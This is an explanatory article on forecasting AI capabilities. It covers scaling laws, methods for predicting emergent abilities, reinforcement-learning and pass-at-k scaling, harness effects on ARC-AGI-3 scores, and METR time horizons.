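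Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. That favoured the law, but the network was given the model's own early accuracies, while the law was a single curve per task, fitted to other models and applied to the new one. The early accuracies mattered a great deal, because a version of the network given only those, without loss or token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement. They were not sufficient, though. Another neural network, which its developers had trained to extend learning curves in general, was also given the first 20% and did only about as well as the logistic law.

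The logistic law also used the average loss on general web text, whereas Meta and Bhagia et al. used the task loss. The result therefore doesn't show that the network would beat their methods by the same margin.

Hu and colleagues tested the network on new random seeds, new training text and other model families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different design. On these other families, the logistic law and the broken power law had errors about four times as large as on new seeds, and the network was still more accurate than either. On 13 tasks left out of its training, the network also had a lower error than logistic laws fitted to those tasks.

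The network also gives a range for each forecast. These ranges should have contained 80% of the actual scores, and they contained about 78%. The network was right 76.6% of the time when predicting which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. A developer could use such predictions to stop the less promising run early.

All 66 tasks are classification tasks, in which the model chooses between given answers, so the results do not cover writing programs or solving problems step by step. The largest model had twelve times as many parameters as any in the network's training data, but the network was given the first fifth of that model's training run, so it extrapolated over at most a fivefold increase in training. A developer can use the network to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict the scores of a model whose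 training has not begun.

Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier laws failed because their formulas were too restrictive, not because of anything fundamental to the problem. Their results support this for scores that develop in ways similar to those in the 144 runs. If the first sign of an ability comes after the last observation, a neural network has no more information for predicting it than a formula does.

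## Can an ability be predicted before any model shows it?

When every available model scores at chance level on a task, forecasters need evidence beyond those scores. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use the term "emergence prediction" for predicting the scale at which an ability will appear from models that have not reached that scale. Researchers have tried measuring extremely low pass rates, fine-tuning existing models on the task, and separating easy questions from hard ones.

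### How much a score of zero leaves open

A model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. If that chance is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest pass rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true pass rate as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.003% takes 100,000 straight failures. Two models with pass rates of 0.001% and 0.5% will therefore probably both score zero in 100 attempts, though one succeeds 500 times as often as the other. If a tester could measure the difference, a curve that looks flat might turn out to have a slope.

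### Sampling until the model succeeds

Shengding Hu, Xin Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, estimate a model's pass rate on a problem with a procedure they call PassUntil. The model attempts the problem until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They cap the attempts at 100,000 on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

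An estimate of the success rate on one problem is rough. If the true rate is 0.1%, the first success will usually come between the 50th and 3,000th attempts, which gives estimates from 2% down to 0.03%. The researchers therefore look at trends over many problems and several models.

Researchers trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. Like OpenAI, they fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate, using either the average for the whole test or each problem separately. Fitting each problem separately matters because pass rates rise at very different speeds. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% across the small models. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only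 0.8%.

OpenAI left out the hardest problems when it forecast GPT-4's results. Hu and colleagues included such problems. They predicted the loss on the reference answer, then converted it into a pass rate using the relationship between the two that they had measured on easier problems. The table compares both kinds of forecast with the results. In Date Understanding, the model has to work out dates, and in Emoji Movie it has to name a film from a row of emojis.

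| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from test average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the separate forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, the separate forecast was off by 19%, and the simpler forecast was more accurate.

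These forecasts of very low scores were accurate, but the target model used only about two and a half times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. It still failed almost every time on two of the tasks. On an ordinary test of the 41 Emoji Movie problems, with one attempt at each, it would score zero about nine times in ten. The experiment shows that scores can follow a regular trend even when their curve looks flat, but not that anyone can extrapolate the trend to the point where the model becomes useful.

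Small errors matter more when a forecast extends further. Suppose a model trained with 10^20 FLOP succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one trained with 10^21 FLOP succeeds 10 times in 100,000. Extending the power law gives a pass rate of about 5% at 10^26 FLOP. If the second model had happened to succeed 15 times, the forecast would have reached 5% at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute.

### When the trend speeds up

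The power law also fails on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must infer an odd rule from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate rose increasingly faster than the power law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge whether the power law held.

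They proved that, under their power law, this acceleration could not come from problems that require several steps. If every step improves according to the law, the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits it.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits (groups of connected parts that do a particular job) that can each solve the problem. In the invented example below, both circuits follow the power law, and the model always uses the better one.

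| Model | Circuit A | Circuit B | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034% | Practically zero | 0.034% |
| 2 | 0.075% | 0.0006% | 0.075% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.075% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.29% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.53% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The first three models fit the law for circuit A perfectly. A forecaster would predict 0.53% for the fifth model, which scores 7.5%. Even unlimited sampling would not improve the forecast, because circuit B contributes nothing to the small models' results.

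Hu and colleagues found that an equation based on two circuits fit their curves better than the simple law, though it also has more constants. They describe their test of the explanation as superficial. They fitted the curves for these tasks after seeing all the results and did not claim to predict them.

PassUntil also requires that random guessing score zero, so it does not suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses would hide any small improvement. Written answers can also be right by chance. The researchers removed nine of their original 50 Emoji Movie problems, mostly because the film's title was a common word such as "it", which small and large models produced by accident about equally often.

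### Fine-tuning models that are still at chance

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training models on a task makes their scores begin to rise at lower compute. Forecasters can therefore measure improvement earlier, but only in models that have had this extra training. Snell and colleagues try to correct for that by varying the amount of extra training and extrapolating to zero.

They measure scale by the model's loss L before fine-tuning, and describe onset with a line that is flat and then rises:

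score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score before onset, E is the loss at onset, and A sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls below E. With more practice, onset moves to weaker models, so E is higher. The researchers describe the shift with what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples for the task and k, α and C are constants. They fit both equations together, then set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

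Suppose k is 0.01, α is 2 and C is 1.80, with natural logarithms. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.53 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2.28 after 1,000 and 2.08 after 200. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe all three onsets. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the equation predicts onset at a loss of 1.83, which is lower than any of the developer's models has reached.

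The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the law only to the 3-billion-parameter model at successive stages of its training, when its scores were at or close to chance. They then used the larger models to find the actual onset. CoLA, one of the four benchmarks, tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

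| Benchmark | Predicted loss at onset | Actual loss at onset | Longest successful lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The last column shows how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, prediction was possible using models trained with less than a quarter of the compute of the first model to score above chance. Sampling answers from these models could not have predicted the ability, because guessing already scores 25%. The researchers also found that scores based on the model's log-probabilities stayed flat on MMLU and CommonsenseQA before any model scored above chance.

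Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it comes within 0.1 nats, which is a loose standard for such short leads. Meta's Llama 2 models were all trained on the same amount of text, and the loss fell by 0.1 nats between the 13-billion-parameter version and the 34-billion-parameter version, which used 2.6 times as much compute. An error of that size could be larger than the whole lead on CommonsenseQA or CoLA. The errors in the table are smaller, but the ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true onset contained it on only two of the four benchmarks.

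The predictions are also sensitive to the data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on two random samples of examples of each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only one of the samples gave an error of 0.035 nats, while using only the other gave an error of 1.56 nats. Leaving out the last stage of the small model's training raised the error on the same benchmark from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The researchers also compared equations on the same four benchmarks they used to report success, so a test on new tasks would be stronger evidence.

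### The APPS forecast

Snell and colleagues also forecast when an ability that none of their models had would appear. They used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of them. With fine-tuning, the ability again appeared in weaker models. From the emergence law, they estimated that a Llama 2 model without fine-tuning would need about 325 billion parameters to begin solving these problems, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

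Nobody can check this without training a larger Llama 2 on the same text. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 falls within the range, but it was trained on far more text, so its results would not settle the question. The range also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The researchers converted loss into parameters using a curve with three constants, fitted to four losses they read from a graph. Changing only the statistical method for estimating the onset widened the range to 225–830 billion parameters.

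The researchers do not know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that more scale would have produced anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has but does not use. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on the point at which the ability appeared, while even a very restricted adjustment of the model's parameters shifted that point about as much as full fine-tuning did. The researchers also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and that its fourfold lead is far short of the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

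### Separating easy questions from hard ones

A flat average can also hide opposite changes. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where performance rises suddenly, including MMLU. They sorted the questions by how well models below the point where the rise begins had answered them. They measured performance with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability.

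Performance on easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The next table gives invented average shares for the correct option on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% | 39% |

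The third model is already improving on hard questions, although the average score on the whole test shows no apparent improvement until the fourth model. A forecaster might be able to tell from this early improvement that the average will soon rise.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain distractions of the kind that cause inverse scaling. To answer one MMLU question, for example, a model must identify where heat does not flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave an average probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "not" and 18% to the correct answer. For easy questions, they suggest the explanation is double descent, in which a network's errors on new examples fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. Wu and Lo did not test either explanation directly.

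Part of the pattern may come from the sorting, because the researchers used the same small models to sort the questions and to plot the trends. When models guess, some questions look easy and others look hard by luck. If larger models guess with more confidence, scores will rise on the questions that looked easy by luck and fall on those that looked hard, even though no model has learned anything. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting trends for the other half would help separate luck from real differences in difficulty.

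To make forecasts, Wu and Lo use a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below onset.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the same small models.

On MMLU, this method predicted a sharp rise that an ordinary S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also predicted performance fairly well but missed the acceleration. The researchers show the comparison in graphs but don't give numerical errors.

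The forecasts also relied on hindsight. The researchers identified the onset by eye from the full results and fitted their curves to the data up to that point, which a real forecaster could not do. When they tried earlier cut-offs, most forecasts still had about the right shape, but one on MMLU failed. For hard questions they used a parabola, which must keep rising once it has turned upwards. For easy questions they chose a more flexible polynomial, partly because they knew that performance would eventually rise. Some other polynomials gave poor forecasts. Performance eventually rose on every task they tried to predict, so the tests do not show how often the method would wrongly predict a rise on a task that stays flat.

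*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups questions by how performance on them changes across a series of small models, to avoid fitting one formula to questions that improve in different ways. But if every small model completely fails a set of questions, the results for those questions are identical, so the grouping can't separate the ones the next model will solve from the ones far beyond it.

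### Choosing a method

The methods suit different tasks, and the models in their tests were small by current standards.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Largest model used to check a forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Answers that a computer can check, and a chance level of zero | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | Progress may speed up |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | Sensitive to which examples and models are in the fit |
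| Grouping by difficulty | Multiple-choice questions of varied difficulty, and many models | About 10^24 FLOP | Cut-off and curves chosen with hindsight |

Suppose a safety team wants to know when models will be able to break into a computer system. A program can check whether an attempt worked, so the team could use repeated sampling. But at 10 cents per attempt, 100,000 attempts would cost $10,000 per problem per model, and long tasks may cost much more. Fine-tuning would need fewer attempts, but the team would have to collect examples of successful attacks and train a model on them, which is dangerous. Grouping by difficulty would require turning the task into multiple-choice questions. Wu and Lo tried to extend this method to unscrambling words, but could not find a continuous score that both separated easy from hard questions and tracked the share of correct answers.

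### Signs inside the network

Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal parts produce its answers. If they know which parts an ability depends on, they may be able to watch those parts develop while the score is still flat. A quantity that tracks this development is called a progress measure.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tests whether induction can be predicted before it appears. Induction is the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Earlier research had found that before a model learns induction, one of its attention heads learns to look at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds, and predicted that induction would follow once this head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed threshold. The prediction came a median of 975 training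 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the loss was equally good at ranking the networks by when they would learn induction, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then tested the rule, without changing it further, on 20 new networks, half of them wider and half trained on a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them. The rule was less reliable when looking at the previous token also helped with something other than induction. In a language designed to have this property, the rule predicted induction in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning it. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement in copying. Changing the training settings changed how many steps ahead the warning came, though it still tended to come about 84% of the way to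 the onset of induction.

This preprint by a single researcher is careful work on a very simple ability. It predicts when the ability will appear during one network's training, rather than how large a model must be to acquire it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives stronger evidence that such internal parts cause the jumps. In tasks such as copying text and completing patterns, abilities always appeared abruptly as the network learned a relevant attention pattern. The timing varied with the network's initial parameters. When the researchers inserted the learned pattern into an earlier version of the network, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and in more of the training runs.

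These results make some sudden jumps look less mysterious, but researchers had to know what to look for. They learned about the parts behind induction by studying networks that could already do it, and they also took the inserted patterns from trained networks. For an ability that no model has, a forecaster would have to guess which parts it will need, or hope it uses parts already known from other tasks.

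### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All these methods start from a task that somebody has already chosen. If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody can sample attempts at it, collect practice examples or look for its precursors. The fantasy game that Ganguli and colleagues describe led to this kind of surprise when players found uses of GPT-3 that its makers had not intended.

Automated searches can widen the range of tests. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a system that generates questions to find a model's unexpected weaknesses, then groups them into broader tasks. Weaker models did better than stronger ones on some of these tasks, which standard benchmarks might miss. But the system can only test models that already exist, and it was designed to find failures rather than new abilities.

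Developers can also underestimate a behaviour they know about because it is too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given harmful response, then extrapolate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. A developer can use this method to predict that a model which seemed safe in a small trial will sometimes help with dangerous chemistry once millions of people use it. However, the method only predicts the effect of using the same model more, and the developer must already have decided to look for dangerous chemistry.

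## Do the laws cover reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time?

Most of the laws described so far predict a score from the compute used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the responses that earned a reward more likely. They let models write long reasoning before answering, and testers may allow many attempts, add solved examples to the prompt or provide tools. The same pretrained model can get very different scores depending on these choices, so a formula based only on pretraining compute cannot predict them all.

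Developers are increasing both reinforcement learning compute and the room models have for longer reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google raised the amount its newest model can write in one response from 64,000 tokens to a million.

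### A curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues propose an S-shaped curve for a given model and set of training problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

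Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 65%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 37% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 47.5% after 4,000, 58% after 16,000 and 63% after 64,000. If B were 2, the pass rate would rise more slowly at first, to 32% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but it would reach 63% after 16,000.

The main test used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the curve to results between about 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. They left out the first 1,500 hours because the pass rate rises quickly at first, before it settles into the S-shape. They also extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, with similar success.

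The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% without the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off near 65%.

However, both tests extrapolated over less than a threefold increase in compute, well short of the hundredfold standard that Stumpf and Porter proposed. They also continued runs whose early results the researchers had seen. Such extrapolations can help researchers decide whether to extend a run, but the tests do not show that anyone could predict the ceiling before starting one.

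Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to compare training methods, because the method that looks better early may have the lower ceiling. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. Small technical changes can also change the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer who changes the training method therefore has to estimate the constants again.

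### Familiar problems and new tasks

The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection, which were of the same kind as those the model had practised on. Scores on the 2024 AIME competition, a side check, also rose steadily. In runs that used fewer problems per model update, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising. A forecast for familiar problems can therefore be right even when the model has stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

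In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curves on new tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with 200 steps of reinforcement learning, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a simpler law, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They then continued both runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute used for the fit. The predictions were good on mathematics benchmarks but less reliable on programming and planning.

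The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, which has no ceiling, while the other model's scores flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted. No one could have told from the early results which law would fit better later. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the training, that both formulas are good approximations over a short range. This helps explain why they fit so well, but it doesn't justify trusting either over a long range.

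### Many attempts at the same problem

Krajewski and colleagues included the number of attempts in their formula for scores on programming problems. An earlier study, by Brown and colleagues (2024), found a power law in the number of attempts alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give it as

−log(average pass-at-k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where pass-at-k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. When only a small share of problems remains unsolved, the left side is about equal to that share.

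This is puzzling because no single problem follows a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. The table shows an easy problem, which the model solves half the time, and a hard one, which it solves once in a thousand attempts.

| Attempts | Easy problem solved | Hard problem solved | Average |
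|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

After ten attempts, nearly all further improvement comes from the hard problem. The average rises in two waves, so it doesn't follow a power law with two problems either. But a benchmark with many levels of difficulty can produce one, because problems of intermediate difficulty are solved between those waves. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many unsolved.

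Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. A smaller b means that more problems are extremely hard, so the average improves more slowly with extra attempts. They confirmed this explanation with Pythia models on 128 competition problems. Results on each problem improved exponentially with more attempts, and enough problems had tiny success rates to produce a power law overall.

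A forecaster can also use the explanation to predict when the law will fail. If the model solves every problem at least 1% of the time, the unsolved share will eventually fall much faster than a power law. If it can never solve some of the problems, the solved share will level off below 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating how success rates on one attempt vary between problems, then calculating pass-at-k from that. In simulations with a known exponent, this method's estimates of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. On the Pythia results, the two methods agreed closely when both used all the data, so the evidence that the new method does better with few attempts comes from the simulations.

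Reinforcement learning can change which problems a model ever solves, so a scaling law fitted before this training may not hold afterwards. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and after training it solves the first in 60% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues often observed this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%.

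Reinforcement learning appears to change how often a model chooses each strategy. In a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies among the model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. This narrowing helps if the favoured strategy works, but it can remove the rare successes that repeated attempts depend on.

A high pass-at-k is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. A program can test code automatically, but someone who asks for medical advice 1,000 times has no similar way to find the correct answer.

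### Examples in the prompt

The amount of helpful material in the prompt can be another variable in a law. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, propose

score = [1 − e^(−A·(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − e^(−B·(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

where C is training compute, n is the length of the prompt in tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The penalty is close to 1 for ordinary prompts and drops to almost zero when a prompt is longer than the model can handle. The brackets are multiplied because examples help only as far as the model is able to use them. With the constants for arithmetic, the first bracket is about 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.23 for the 70-billion version. However many examples the prompt contains, the predicted scores cannot exceed 13% and 23%.

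The researchers fitted the law to 12 versions of Llama 2, with prompts of up to 511 solved examples. The average error was 1 percentage point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation. All 12 versions came from two original models, whose training compute differed by a factor of only two. A and C₀ have the same effect, so the first bracket effectively has two adjustable constants. Two levels of compute are just enough to set them, so the fit barely tests whether the bracket has the right shape.

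Tests on five other models are more informative. Each model was tested on three tasks, and 13 of the 15 prediction errors were below 7 points, but Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense questions. By Montgomery and colleagues' figures, the largest model used about 80 times as much compute as the smallest. That is slightly less than two orders of magnitude, though they describe the range as three.

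### One model, many scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games where the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person. The ratio of the person's actions to the model's is squared, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% on that level.

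*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was about 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published both results on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows the score and total cost at each reasoning-effort setting.

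| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, so more reasoning did not always help. The best result there was also the cheapest, so a law that predicted higher scores from higher spending would have been wrong in this case.

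OpenAI had already found that the harness had a large effect on the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

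Comparisons between models are therefore easy to get wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

People can also build a harness specifically for the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They report that Sol then scored 95% on the public games, but they reran low-scoring games with a stronger setting and kept the better score, and ARC Prize had not verified the result. Success on known games may not transfer to new ones. At the launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0%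 on an unfamiliar one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore accepts general settings that all of a developer's customers can use but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. That rule cannot prevent developers from preparing a model for the benchmark during training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private test of similar games. The smaller gain is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 but does not prove it.

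### What would a law for "the" score predict?

All 12 results in the table for Astra come from the same pretrained model, so pretraining compute cannot explain the differences between them. Anyone using a scaling law has to specify which of these scores it is meant to predict.

A scaling law could apply to one fixed setup, such as the Standard harness. This makes models comparable, but the forecast may be far too low for people who use a better setup, as Sol's results show. A law could instead predict the best score that anyone can get from a model, much as Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the best scores that post-training could achieve for a given compute budget. That is closer to what a safety team needs to know, but the best score can rise after the model is finished, whenever someone invents a better harness.

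Another option is to include the conditions in the formula, as researchers have done for the number of attempts and the length of the prompt. A harness is harder to include because it has no obvious quantity to extrapolate. The conditions also affect one another. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised Astra's score by 27.5 points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 points on the Provider Adapter, where the score was already near its limit. A forecaster therefore cannot measure the benefit of extra reasoning in one setup and add it to a score from another.

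## What does this mean for forecasts of AI capabilities?

To apply any of these laws to next year's leading models, a forecaster would need to know how much compute developers will use. Nobody has published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Even with a figure for pretraining, the forecaster would have to guess how much post-training and reasoning the models will get. Most public forecasts therefore plot ability against release date instead of compute and extend the trend from past models.

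When a graph plots the ability of AI models over time, time stands in for everything developers do to improve them, such as buying more chips and finding better training methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers use four times as much compute each year and that better methods make each operation three times as productive, a twelvefold gain. If ability rises with the logarithm of that gain and compute growth then drops to twofold a year, progress slows by 28%, which could not have been predicted from the graph of past models alone.

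### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The model usually takes much less time than a person.

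METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h·(1/4)^(1/β).

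If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. With the same h and a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

The unit is easy to understand, and testers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters as calling this measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

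However, users cannot tell from a model's horizon which tasks it can do. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

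### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues to compare models released years apart, such as in 2023 and 2026.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 40% on benchmark A, a newer one scores 85% on A and 10% on B, and the newest scores 70% on B. The oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because the middle model's scores show that B is much harder than A.

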